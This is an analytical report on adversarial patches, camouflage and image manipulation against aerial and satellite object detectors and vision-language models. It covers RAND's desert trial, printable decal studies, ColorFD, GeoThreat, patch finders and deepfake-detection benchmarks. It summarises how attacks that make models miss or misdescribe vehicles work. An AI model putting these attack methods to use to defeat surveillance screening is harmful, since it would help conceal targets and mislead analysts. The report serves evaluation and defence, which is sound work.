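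Scores and detections can also lead to opposite conclusions about what works. Woo and Lee conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow during the search does not make patterns more effective, because it made the average reduction in score smaller. But in their own results, patterns computed with simulated weather lowered average precision more in all three arrangements they tried, both in clear images and in bad weather. False alarms also lower average precision, so it isn't a pure count of missed vehicles, but it is closer than the score reduction to what an analyst would experience.

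A random pattern on the roof cut average precision from 56.22 to 20.01 percent, and the computed pattern cut it to 5.98 percent. About seven-tenths of the computed pattern's effect therefore came from covering the roof with any busy pattern. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed designs. Their scores support that better than their average precision does, since the random roof pattern reduced scores by 29 percent and the computed one by 73 percent.

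### A decal that a printer can reproduce

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports the most careful recent test. It counts an attack as successful only if a model misses a vehicle that it detected without a decal, then subtracts the success rate of an ordinary marking of the same size to isolate the effect of the adversarial pattern.

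Shrestha and colleagues also built the limits of printing into the search. Earlier studies had penalised colours far from a standard list, but this team printed a chart of 216 colours on their own printer, scanned it, and found that the available palette was about 46 percent less colourful than the one their program had used. They restricted the search to colours the printer could produce, detail coarse enough for the camera to record, and a decal that would fit on one flat panel.

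The tests used images from a simulated city, with 2,534 views of three vehicles that had not been used in the search. The decals had little effect on the four detectors. The detectors lost between 2.9 and 6.8 percent of vehicles with the computed decals, compared with between 1.1 and 4.9 percent with ordinary markings. The net effect never exceeded 2.6 percentage points, even for the one detector whose internals the team knew. Models that label every pixel, instead of drawing a box around each object, were much more vulnerable. The most vulnerable one had a net loss of 59.6 points, although it had found only 27 percent of the vehicles to begin with.

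Printing limits did not reliably protect against the attack. Restricting the pattern to colours the printer could produce strengthened the attack on three of the six standard pixel-labelling models and weakened it on two of the four detectors. The team tested whether duller colours or a smaller palette explained the result, but neither did, and they did not identify the cause.

The camera's height mattered much more. With the camera almost directly overhead, the decal succeeded against one pixel-labelling model in 69 percent of cases below 30 metres and 4 percent above 50 metres. From higher up, each pixel covers more of the decal and averages out its detail. The success rate also fell as the camera moved to the side, and was zero beyond 60 degrees from vertical. The detectors showed no clear pattern of this kind, perhaps because the decals had so little effect on them at any angle.

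In the simulated cases that Shrestha and colleagues illustrate, detectors that missed a vehicle usually did so narrowly. Scores of 0.57 to 0.90 fell to between 0.42 and 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 would have detected those vehicles but also raised more false alarms. In the Dutch study, by contrast, scores fell to near zero.

### No successes in 21 trials

Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal and stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles. A small model photographed from close by fills as much of the picture as a real vehicle does from far away, so they could imitate a drone's height indoors and on a driveway. They took 24 pairs of pictures, one with the decal and one without. The equivalent height fell within the range they had simulated in 21 pairs, and the detector still found the vehicle in all 21.

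No successes in 21 trials does not mean that the decal never works. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹. The largest p that would still produce such a run at least 5 percent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

After 21 straight failures, the success rate is at most 13.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This does not rule out the 12.1 percent that the team's simulation predicted, because at that rate 21 straight failures would happen about 7 percent of the time.

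The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but the 21 pairs were only partly so because they came from seven camera positions. Counting each position as one trial gives a limit of about 35 percent. The decal did succeed once outside the simulated range, at the closest distance, where the detector's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that they would need around 100 pairs to distinguish the predicted rate from zero, and they warn against applying the limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

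Shrestha and colleagues leave open whether there is a real gap between simulation and practice, but say that one is more plausible because two earlier studies, a RAND trial in which printed patches failed and a paper by Woo and Lee, also suggest it. However, the physical data in Woo and Lee's paper come from Du and colleagues, whom Shrestha and colleagues cite elsewhere as having shown that patterns do work outdoors. Those data can support either reading, because the roof patterns worked well in the street and unevenly in the car park, while the ground patterns performed far worse than in simulation.

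### Attacks without knowledge of the detector

An adversary facing a secret screening model cannot calculate which change to a pattern will lower the detection score. *ColorFD*, the black-box attack on overhead detectors, uses trial and error instead. It uses a few plain coloured squares rather than a detailed pattern, which leaves far fewer choices to search. A program tries many arrangements on an image, records the resulting detections and their scores, and combines the best attempts into new ones.

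The team tested it on 407 aircraft in 100 overhead images, and counted a success when the detector no longer placed a valid box on the aircraft. Its two main versions succeeded against 71 to 95 percent of the aircraft, depending on the detector, compared with 43 to 50 percent for an older black-box method and 3 to 11 percent for random noise. Because random noise had little effect, covering part of the aircraft cannot explain these results.

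ColorFD's success rates differ greatly from the 2.6 points that Shrestha and colleagues found, but the two studies used different targets, models and tasks. ColorFD searches for squares that suit one aircraft in one image, while a printed decal has to work on any vehicle from any height. Shrestha and colleagues measured the effect of this requirement using 24 overhead views and one pixel-labelling model. A printable decal computed for a single view always succeeded, while one that had to serve every vehicle succeeded in 42 percent of those views.

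An adversary who parks an aircraft under a satellite does not have the satellite's image in advance. ColorFD also has to run the model repeatedly, so it would suit someone with a copy of the software or the ability to query a commercial service built on the same model.

In a small physical test, the team stuck coloured paper onto four alloy aircraft models and photographed them with a fixed camera. One detector, YOLOv5u, missed all four, even though the paper colours did not quite match the digital ones and the squares were slightly out of place. But the team cautions that a change in viewpoint, scale or camera position can misalign the squares and weaken the attack, which is a problem for the attacker because satellites and drones move.

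### From drone height to satellite resolution

The car experiments used images taken from no more than about 60 metres above the ground. At that height in the simulated city, each pixel covered about 8 centimetres, and the decal was already failing against the pixel-labelling model. Each pixel in xView, a public collection of satellite images, covers 30 centimetres. A one-square-metre roof pattern, about the size of the one Du and colleagues printed, would occupy about 11 pixels in those images, too few to preserve much of a computed design.

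The usual digital tests can conceal how large a pattern would be in reality, because a program can paste one in at any size. For example, according to RAND's *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), a patch 160 pixels square pasted into an xView image would measure 48 metres on each side if someone built it, covering 2,304 square metres.

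For satellite screening, printed patterns seem more plausible on large objects such as aircraft and ships. On an airliner 60 metres long and wide, the larger of the Dutch team's patterns would measure about 12 metres a side and occupy 40 by 40 pixels at xView's resolution. A sheet that size would be cumbersome but possible, and much smaller than a net over the whole aircraft. However, the published physical tests have used only cars and small models.

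### Newer detectors

Patterns used to transfer poorly between detectors. Du and colleagues noted that those computed to hide people from YOLOv2 worked badly against YOLOv3. Recent work at ground level has had more success. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that its patches, which target driving scenes, remained effective against YOLOv8, YOLO11 and RT-DETR2, whose architecture is of a different type. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) found strong transfer among YOLO versions and between those and Faster R-CNN, another common design.

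Patches that weren't designed to fool a detector are much less effective. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches made for a different task on detectors using ordinary photographs. YOLOv8's average precision fell only from 36.69 to 33.41 percent. Adding image noise as well lowered it to 15.87 percent, but the comparison includes no figure for noise alone, so the patches may have contributed little to that drop.

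The evidence that printed patterns transfer to new detectors is weaker for aerial views. Shrestha and colleagues tested their decals on four detectors, and the net effect on one of them, YOLOv8, was between 0.5 and 2.6 points. A pedestrian close to a street camera fills much more of the picture than a truck seen from 50 metres up, so a patch on the pedestrian covers many more pixels. New tests are needed before the ground-level results can be applied to overhead screening.

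Covering the whole vehicle gives the attacker more pixels to alter. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the US Army's research laboratory, used an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs, some taken from directly overhead. They trained the generator to lower a detector's score while keeping the vehicle's shape and matching colours in the scene. One version copies the ground right next to the vehicle. The other copies something common to the whole scene, so the vehicle would not need repainting each time it moved.

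Fang and colleagues report that the camouflage reduced average precision by more than 38 percent, also worked on detectors it had not been trained against, and showed "promising" physical transfer. An analyst would probably find a printed patch suspicious, whereas paint that looks like ordinary camouflage could lower the detector's score without drawing attention. However, paint would take much longer to apply and change than a sheet laid over a roof.

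### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, could check a detector's results or search images themselves. Attacks on detectors do not automatically work on these models, because a model that produces sentences has no objectness score to lower. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) observes that existing physical attacks work better on detectors, whose outputs are simpler. It proposes camouflage that covers a vehicle's whole surface to mislead driving models, but for street-level rather than aerial views.

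Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) showed in *GeoThreat* that an attacker can steer a model that describes overhead images towards a chosen false description. Their program makes small changes to an image until several publicly available image encoders, the components that turn pixels into something a language model can use, represent it much as they would a different target image. The altered image also misled general-purpose models and one built for overhead imagery, even though the program had not used those models' internals. A model could therefore describe a scene that isn't there, which might mislead an analyst more than no description would.

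GeoThreat alters the image file, so the attacker needs access to the image somewhere between the sensor and the model. Researchers do not appear to have tested printed patterns against vision-language models in aerial images. These models can use the tracks, shadows and vehicles around a target, so they might recognise a truck despite a patterned roof. They might equally describe the pattern as harmless cargo and miss the truck.

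## RAND's desert trial and its case that the threat is overstated

RAND, an American policy research organisation, printed adversarial patches, filmed them from a drone in the California desert and could not get them to work. Hartnett and colleagues published the result in June 2022 in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* and suggested that the real-world threat might be overstated. That December, Zhang and colleagues, including all five members of the first team, used the trial to argue more broadly that a military opponent would usually have better ways to hide things.

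### A Jeep in Kern County

The team used a property in Kern County with cabins, a garage, Joshua trees and parked vehicles. A drone followed a Jeep Wrangler around the property and recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 122 metres), though in some shots the drone climbed or swooped in. The sun glared off the Jeep, dust rose behind it and trees sometimes hid part of it. These conditions made the Jeep harder to detect, but they also distorted the patches.

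Hartnett and colleagues ran four versions of one detector, Faster R-CNN, on the footage. All four were first trained on everyday photographs. The team trained three of them further, one on satellite images, one on images of cars taken from aircraft, and one on drone pictures of a Humvee in the desert. They tuned none of the four to the Jeep or the property.

The patches also worked differently from the ones Du and colleagues used on cars in Adelaide, which lowered the detector's score for the car itself. RAND's program searched for a pattern that would increase the detector's total error. Such a patch draws many false detections to itself and sometimes suppresses detections of real objects elsewhere in the picture, so it acts partly as a decoy. It would be poorly suited to hiding a Jeep from the roof, because the false detections would mark the Jeep's location, but the team put it there to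 film it against many backgrounds. They also laid patches on the ground along the route.

### Success in digital images

Before printing the patches, the team pasted them into test images from the detectors' own datasets. The results below for the larger patches are average precision and average recall, each averaged over looser and stricter requirements for how closely a predicted box must fit the object.

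| Detector's further training | No patch: precision / recall | Random pattern: precision / recall | Computed patch: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 5% / 12% | 3% / 7% | 2% / 3% |
| Aircraft images of cars | 45% / 62% | 27% / 38% | 0% / 1% |
| Drone images of a Humvee | 71% / 77% | 71% / 76% | 2% / 73% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise these tests as cutting detection rates to nearly zero on all three models, but they measure detection rates by average precision. The Humvee detector's recall hardly changed, because it still found the Humvee but now raised many false alarms as well. Average recall counts even low-scoring detections, so a strict threshold might have removed some of them. Only the car detector went from finding most objects to finding almost none, and a random pattern of the same size had already lowered its recall by 24 points.

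Two of the four detectors barely worked before anyone attacked them. The satellite detector had a precision of 5 percent, compared with about 22 percent for the basic model that the dataset's organisers had released. The version without further training scored zero on overhead images.

### Failure after printing

The main printed patches were four feet (1.2 metres) square. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which one worked as intended. No false detections appeared on the patch, and the detector still found the Jeep, usually classifying it as some kind of truck.

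The team then checked whether it had made a mistake. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced many false detections, while a photograph of a white wall produced none. A patch pasted digitally into a desert frame also worked, so neither the printer nor the desert scenery had ruined the patterns. But when the team used a phone to photograph the Jeep with several patches attached, the false detections disappeared, which suggested that scale or lighting was the cause.

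The team favours scale as the explanation. At the scale of the digital images, the smaller satellite patch had been about 40 times as wide as the printed one. In another digital test, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5 percent of its size removed the effect. The team says it could not test this explanation directly. The one patch it had designed to tolerate changes in size did no better than the others.

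Zhang and colleagues describe the outcome less starkly. They report that the patches disturbed the detectors up to about 100 feet (30 metres) away, beyond which the camera could no longer record the pattern clearly. In their examples, the detector drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one, an error that would not have kept the image from an analyst.

### What knowledge of the model was worth

RAND's separate experiment on attacker knowledge used CIFAR-10, a public collection of everyday images, rather than intelligence imagery. Each 32-by-32-pixel image shows a single object from one of ten classes. The model had to name the object but didn't have to search for it, and the attacker could change every pixel in the image.

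An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy from 73 to 8 percent, and one with no knowledge cut it to 18 percent. In RAND's three intermediate cases, accuracy fell to 10 percent when the attacker knew the design and training data but not the model's internal values, to 15 percent when the attacker knew only the design, and to 16 percent when the attacker knew only the training data. Random guessing among ten equally common classes would score 10 percent, so even the least informed attacker left the model doing little better than guessing.

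This is hard to reconcile with the publication's own summary, which lists "high knowledge requirements" among the reasons such attacks are infeasible. In a note, Zhang and colleagues call the advantage of knowing such details minor. They suspect that the pictures are so uniform that any substitute model ends up resembling the target. An army attacking a secret detector would not have this advantage, because its images and the detector's would come from different sensors, and their lists of objects would probably differ too. The aerial tests of Shrestha and colleagues do not show whether knowing the detector helps, because their decals had little effect on any detector, known or unknown.

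The RAND team recommended that the Pentagon repeat the experiment on models in service.

### Why an opponent might not bother

RAND's argument also rests on how hard such an attack is to prepare. An army that wants to hide a missile launcher from a screening model has to learn something about the model, then collect and label enough images to build a substitute. The pattern it designs has to work at whatever height and angle, and in whatever light, the other side's sensor captures it. The army can check camouflage netting by flying a drone over the launcher and looking at the result, but it can't test the pattern this way because it has no copy of the secret model.

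A net or a shed needs none of this and hides the launcher from both analysts and software. A patch doesn't hide the launcher from analysts and may well draw their attention. If the other side notices the patch, its engineers can add pictures of it to the training data, and the army has to start again with a new one.

Hartnett and colleagues use a standard from a 2018 critique by Gilmer and colleagues, which holds that a computed attack is a realistic threat only if the attacker has no easier or more effective method. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could print a special sticker, but could also put a bag over the sign. By the same standard, a computed attack by a network intruder is not a realistic threat, because the intruder has more destructive options.

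Moving vehicles make the attack harder still. Zhang and colleagues suppose that a patch works in 99 percent of frames, in video running at 30 frames a second. The average time between detections is then

1 ÷ (30 frames per second × 0.01) = 3.3 seconds

which would be often enough for software to follow the vehicle.

### Where the argument is weaker

The 3.3-second figure assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, as the RAND team says in a note. But they would be related, because the view barely changes in a thirtieth of a second, so a patch that works in one frame will usually work in the next. The patch's 1 percent of failures could all fall within a single 3.6-second stretch of a six-minute video, which would make it much harder for software to build a track.

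Retraining also works only after someone has noticed the attack. Zhang and colleagues concede that this puts the defender at a disadvantage, because a successful attack produces no detection to investigate. They say the time to discovery depends on luck, the frequency of human spot checks, and statistical alerts. A patch that works undetected for three months might be well worth the attacker's effort.

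RAND set aside attacks through the network without testing them, although an intruder who wants to keep one site hidden has reason to avoid visible damage. Hartnett and colleagues give their own reply in a footnote, saying that an attacker could alter images in transit if one service collects them and another processes them.

Other reports share RAND's scepticism about computed patterns and give more weight to cyber attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the RAND work when it warns that attacks developed in academic research may fail in real situations, and says that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical if the attacker has access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many,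 and probably most, adversarial attacks.

The claim that ordinary concealment works better is plausible, but RAND did not test it on optical images. Hartnett and colleagues left that comparison for future work. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for audio, using software that identified speakers correctly 82 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 70 percent under a computed attack, 56 percent with added static, and 32 percent with a lower sampling rate. The crude methods reduced accuracy much more, but the computed attack had been designed to fool transcription software rather than speaker identification.

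RAND's argument is a reason to worry less about patches, but even if ordinary concealment is always better, that doesn't make the screening model more trustworthy. Mud or a tarpaulin may push a truck's score below the threshold while leaving the truck obvious to an analyst. An agency that relies on screening would then miss the truck, just as it would if the adversary had used a computed pattern, and the adversary would have needed fewer resources.

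### Why patterns worked in Adelaide and not in the desert

The desert trial also has limits, most of which the team acknowledges. The team tested one method of attack on one family of detectors. It judged the physical results by looking at frames and did not report how many had a detection and how many did not. Even if each of the 22 sequences had contained a patch and counted as one independent trial, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 12.7 percent by the formula applied to the 21 photographs of model vehicles. Some sequences contained no patch, so the actual upper limit is higher.

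The weak detectors make the result harder to interpret. They should have been easy to fool, which makes the patches' failure more striking, but they also made so many ordinary mistakes in the desert that a modest effect would have been hard to see. Hartnett and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that many real users will also have to adapt a standard model with limited data. That may be true of a small military unit, but it is less likely to be true of NGA, which has people labelling images for its models.

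Du and colleagues had got printed patterns to work a year earlier, under rather different conditions.

| Condition | Adelaide | Kern County |
|---|---|---|
| Camera height | About 40 and 60 metres | Mostly 122 metres, some lower |
| Area of main roof patch | 1.0 square metre | 1.5 square metres |
| Images used to compute the pattern | The same street and car park | Public datasets from elsewhere |
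| Pattern's size in those images | Roughly its printed size | Up to about 40 times its printed width |
| Aim of the pattern | Lower the car's score | Increase the detector's total error |
| Evidence of success | Average score across frames | Visible change in the detections |

Height must have mattered, because with the same camera, RAND's patch at 122 metres would fill only about a third as many pixels as the smaller Adelaide patch at 60 metres. But the desert patches stopped having any effect above about 30 metres, which is lower than either Adelaide camera, so height can't be the whole explanation. Unless RAND's camera recorded much less detail, the way RAND computed its patterns was probably also at fault. The Adelaide team had computed its patterns using images of the places where it later filmed, with the pattern at a realistic size.

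Differences in measurement may also explain part of the disagreement. Du and colleagues counted any fall in a car's average score as a reduction, even for the white car in the car park, whose score could have stayed above the threshold. The RAND team looked for missing boxes, so it might have recorded no effect in that case.

Both trials assumed the attacker had full access to the detector, which a foreign army would probably lack. However, an army can photograph its own bases from above as often as it likes. The Adelaide team had this advantage but the RAND team did not, so in this respect the desert trial was harder for the attacker than a real conflict would be.

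Zhang and colleagues conclude from the trial that an attacker might need patches at least the size of football fields, which would be practical only for stationary targets. This conclusion gives too much weight to distance. A longer lens can compensate for height, and a sensor that can show a truck's shape will also record something of a patch on its roof, though the pattern's fine detail blurs first.

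### Evidence since 2025

Simulations by Shrestha and colleagues make it less likely that RAND's failure was bad luck. They computed decals 1.2 metres wide, the same width as RAND's, against a model that labels every pixel. The decal made the model miss 4.2 percent of the vehicles it had found before when colour and detail were unrestricted, but only 0.1 percent when they were limited to what can be printed. Decals 2 metres wide reached about 15 percent under somewhat different settings. All of these decals had to work on every vehicle and from many heights. The team's patterns did far better when they had to work in only one image, which supports the idea that the Adelaide patterns benefited greatly from being fitted to one place.

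Other recent results favour the attacker. *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a defence for aerial detectors, reports that a printed patch on a car was nearly as effective as its digital version. An undefended detector gave the patched car a confidence score of 0.01, a near-total failure. In a second test, with palm-sized toy cars in motion, the patch still worked despite the blur, and the detector's score was 0.11. However, the experimenters worked in a small area, and toy cars are very different from a convoy filmed at 122 metres.

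*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports success rates above 80 percent for printed patches against drones' vision systems when the search for a patch design allows for changes in height, angle and light, a step RAND had mostly left out. The survey also notes that the field has no standard drone benchmark with physical attacks, so nobody can say how much of the gap between 80 percent and zero comes from better patches rather than easier tests.

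RAND's claim that printed patches are entirely ineffective was too broad even in 2022, and the newer work weakens it further at short range. Its narrower claim, that a single portable pattern is unlikely to hide a moving vehicle from a high-flying camera, has held up better. The desert trial did not test a launcher that stays parked for weeks on ground its owner has photographed from above, which is a much easier case for the attacker.

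## Detecting altered imagery: an In-Q-Tel study and a 2026 benchmark

An army that keeps a launcher parked for weeks has time to tailor an adversarial pattern to the site, but its opponent also has weeks of images in which to notice the pattern. An agency can train a second model to look for adversarial patches rather than rely on an analyst to open the right image tile. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) measured how well this works. Van Etten did the study at IQT Labs, the research arm of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.

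### Ten published patches

Van Etten began with ten patches from earlier papers, some meant to hide people from surveillance cameras and some taken from the Dutch aircraft study. He pasted them at random sizes and positions onto 1,667 tiles of satellite imagery and trained a model to find them. He scored it with the F1 measure, which falls if a model misses objects or raises false alarms:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

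On 1,029 new images, the patch finder had a precision of 0.999, meaning that 99.9% of its detections were real patches. Van Etten argues in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* that if patches are this easy to find, it hardly matters that they confuse an aircraft detector. But he had trained the finder on the same ten patches that appeared in the test images, and an adversary would be unlikely to use a pattern that anyone can download.

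### Twenty-four new patches

The main experiment used VisDrone, a public collection of drone images taken from many heights and angles. Van Etten trained a detector to find buses, cars, trucks and vans. Its F1 score on ordinary images averaged only 0.55, with a high of 0.72 for cars and a low of 0.43 for trucks.

He then computed 24 patches against this detector, varying their size, their colours and how much of the vehicle showed through them. He trained a new patch finder on ten of them and tested it on all 24. The table groups the patches by how much they lowered the vehicle detector's score.

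| Patches | Vehicle detector's F1 (0.55 with no patch) | Fall in vehicle F1 | Patch finder's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.28–0.30 | 45–49% | 0.79–0.89 |
| Four | 0.32–0.36 | 35–42% | 0.79–0.87 |
| Six | 0.41–0.44 | 20–25% | 0.69–0.77 |
| Six | 0.48–0.49 | 11–13% | 0.42–0.70 |
| One, black and white | 0.25 | 55% | 0.13 |
| One, black and white | 0.38 | 31% | 0.12 |

On average, the patches lowered the vehicle detector's F1 from 0.55 to 0.38, while the finder detected the patches with an F1 of 0.68. Apart from the black-and-white pair, the patches that hid vehicles best were also among the easiest to find.

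The finder averaged 0.75 on the ten patches used in training and 0.73 on twelve of the fourteen others, so it had learned something that computed patches have in common. It failed almost completely on the remaining two. Van Etten suspects that this was because they were black and white and the training patches were coloured. That may not be the whole explanation, since the finder scored 0.82 and 0.87 on two training patches with "gray" in their names.

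The fall in F1 probably overstates how many vehicles the detector missed. Van Etten counted a detection as correct only if it named the right class, and he designed some patches to make the detector confuse one class with another, such as a car with a truck. A mislabelled vehicle lowers F1, but the detector still flags it for the analyst. He pasted every patch on digitally. He also did not test random patterns of the same size, so some of the effect may come from covering part of the vehicle.

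### How a patch can give a vehicle away

A patch that hides a vehicle usually lies on it, so finding the patch also locates the vehicle. It also reveals that somebody took trouble to hide it, which makes the detection more interesting than one of an ordinary truck. If an agency runs both models, the vehicle escapes only when both fail:

chance of escape = (1 − v) × (1 − p)

Here v is the chance that the vehicle detector finds the patched vehicle, and p is the chance that the finder detects the patch. The formula assumes the two models fail independently. Van Etten published F1 scores rather than recall, so using them for v and p gives only a rough illustration.

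With no patch, a vehicle goes undetected 1 − 0.55 = 45 percent of the time. With an average patch, it escapes the vehicle detector 62 percent of the time, but it escapes both the detector and the patch finder only 0.62 × 0.32 = 20 percent of the time. If the agency runs a patch finder, the owner would therefore do better to leave the vehicle unpatched. The same is true for 22 of the 24 patches, whose chances of escape range from 8 to 30 percent. The two black-and-white patches raise the chance to 65 and 55 percent.

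Assuming that the two models fail independently is optimistic, because a small or blurred vehicle is hard for both, and Van Etten built them on the same design and trained them on the same imagery. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, the chance of escape with an average patch would be 32 percent, still below 45 percent. Van Etten combines the models by taking the higher of their two F1 scores, which amounts to assuming this worst case. By that measure, four of the 24 patches leave the agency worse off than no patch would.

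The study's results are less informative about false alarms in a real search, because patches were common in its test images, whereas almost every tile in a search of a whole region contains none. A finder that wrongly flagged one tile in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms over a million tiles. An adversary could cause more by laying printed sheets in empty fields as decoys.

### The cost of a less conspicuous pattern

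An adversary could respond by shrinking or fading the patches to make them harder to notice, but this would also make them less effective. In Van Etten's tests, larger and more opaque patches lowered vehicle detection more, with correlations of 0.83 for size and 0.76 for opacity, but they were also easier for the patch detector to find.

Other researchers try to make a patch look natural. They penalise differences from a reference picture, borrow the look of an existing texture, or consider only patterns that an image generator could produce. *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), a review of the field, reports that the resulting loss of effectiveness varies widely. An attack called EMA, which matches a patch's colours to its surroundings, lost at most two points of average precision, while other studies report larger losses.

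The reviewers add that methods developed for ground-level pictures often work poorly on drone images. A rust stain or a cartoon on a shirt may look natural from across a street, but the same image may look odd on a roof seen from above.

Analysts and patch finders can also miss different patches. An analyst would probably notice Van Etten's black-and-white patches at once, although his patch finder almost never detected them. A patch finder might detect a pattern that looks like rust to an analyst. Van Etten did not compute any patches to defeat both of his models together, which a well-informed adversary would try to do.

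### Three kinds of manipulation in one benchmark

A patch finder cannot detect an intruder's edits to an image file if the intruder adds no patch. *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (Zaveri and Maiya, 2026), published in *Remote Sensing*, presents a benchmark that covers both patches and edits without patches. It tests whether models can recognise manipulated satellite images and identify the kind of manipulation. Zaveri and Maiya are at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government.

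The benchmark covers adversarial patches, pixel-level changes and generated content. Pixel-level changes are small adjustments spread across an image, like the ones Szegedy and colleagues used to fool classifiers. Generated content is new imagery produced by a model, which might show a building that does not exist or bare ground where a building stands. Zaveri and Maiya balanced the number of images in each category so that a model could not score well by always guessing the most common one. They tested 20 model designs, including ordinary vision models, models first trained on satellite imagery, and vision-language models.

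The models had the most trouble telling authentic images from those with subtle pixel-level changes. They generally found it easier to detect patches and generated content, as long as the test images resembled the training images. Analysts would not see the pixel-level changes either, so an intruder with access to the file could deceive both analysts and software. RAND considers it unlikely, however, that an adversary could inject such noise directly into a remote sensor.

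Zaveri and Maiya also compare one general detector with separate detectors for each kind of manipulation, and discuss strengths and limitations of both. Part of the trade-off is simple arithmetic. If three specialised detectors each wrongly flag 2 percent of authentic images, and their errors are independent, together they flag

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9 percent

A general detector makes only one decision per image, but it has to learn several very different signs of tampering. Specialised detectors are easier to replace individually as attacks change, though an agency needs to know which kinds of attack to prepare for.

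In further tests, the models did worse on variants of a manipulation that were missing from their training data, and on images from outside the benchmark. Zaveri and Maiya therefore warn that a high benchmark score does not guarantee reliable screening in practice.

### Generated images from unfamiliar sources

Satellite imagery is now easy to generate. Brumfiel reports in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) that Google withdrew a new feature after objections from journalists, human rights advocates and analysts who work with public sources. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) that the feature had made it much easier to do harm.

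In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee measured how unfamiliar material affects detectors. They assembled 18,410 images from six collections of real overhead imagery, eight image generators and several editing methods. They trained five detectors to tell wholly generated images from real ones, then tested them on familiar material, on images from new generators, and on images from new generators together with real images from new sources.

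The two best detectors were 99 percent accurate on familiar material. Accuracy fell to 85 and 89 percent with new generators, and to 82 and 81 percent when the real images also came from new sources. In that last test, another detector, Co-Spy, classified 46 percent of the authentic images as fake. An agency that started buying images from a new satellite company could see a similar rise in false alarms without any attack.

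Even the detectors with better results would be hard to use in a search for rare fakes. On unfamiliar material, the detector with 82 percent accuracy recognised 93 percent of real images and 72 percent of fakes. At those rates, in a set of 10,000 images containing ten fakes, it would flag about seven of the fakes and about 700 authentic images. Analysts would have to check roughly 100 flagged images for each fake they found.

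More training images alone do not solve this. Detectors trained on a collection of a million images averaged 63 percent on other collections, where guessing would score 50. Those trained on the Oak Ridge collection, which has about 2 percent as many images, averaged 71 percent. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) describes a detector trained on two older collections together, in the hope that it would generalise better. When Arndt and colleagues tested those two collections separately, detectors trained on them averaged 60 and 64 percent on other collections.

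An intruder hiding one launcher would probably edit a small area and leave the rest of the image authentic. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues built a small test set for this case, with 30 edited images and 30 authentic ones (*Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, 2026). They kept pasted objects at the correct physical size and recorded details of how the satellite took each picture. Many earlier fakes were too easy to spot because they contained blurred areas, warped objects or website logos.

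The larger Oak Ridge collection also tests how well models mark the edited pixels. One model scored an F1 of 0.95 on the older collection it had trained on, but only 0.27 on the Oak Ridge images. Training on the Oak Ridge images raised the latter score to 0.80. Objects copied from elsewhere in the same picture remained among the hardest edits to locate, perhaps because they share its lighting, sensor noise and compression. A patch of forest copied over a vehicle to hide it would have the same advantage.

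### What signatures and second images can show

Provenance checks establish where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it, without relying on visible signs of tampering. To create a digital signature, the supplier's software reduces the file to a short fingerprint and signs that fingerprint with a secret key. The agency recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signature using the supplier's public key. Changing even one pixel changes the fingerprint, so this check catches the subtle edits that the models in Zaveri and Maiya's benchmark were worst at detecting.

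A valid signature shows only that the file has not changed since someone with the key signed it. An image that an intruder alters before the supplier signs it, or alters and signs with a stolen key, will pass the check. Ordinary processing also invalidates signatures, because software that cuts an image into tiles or adjusts its contrast creates new files, and each needs a new signature from a system that the agency trusts.

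The supplier itself can also deliver an altered image. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, recounts how Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists bought an aerial image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands in 2013. Somebody had replaced a weapons storage area with trees, fields and invented roads. A signature added when the image was sold would have been valid despite the alteration.

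Comparing the image with one from another supplier can expose this kind of alteration. In August 2026, the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that squares of copied trees covered a Russian military site near St Petersburg on Yandex Maps. Images from other providers showed the buildings and paved areas underneath. The repeated trees also made the edit noticeable, but Strick notes that a more varied edit, perhaps made with AI, could have been much harder to see. Government agencies can also check public imagery against classified information (Defense One, 2021).

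This comparison works best for objects that don't move. If a launcher appears in one supplier's image but not in another's from the following day, somebody may have edited the second file, or the crew may have driven it away. The two suppliers also need to be independent, because an intruder at a shared distributor could alter both images. An agency has to compare images routinely, or at least a random sample of them, not only when something looks wrong.

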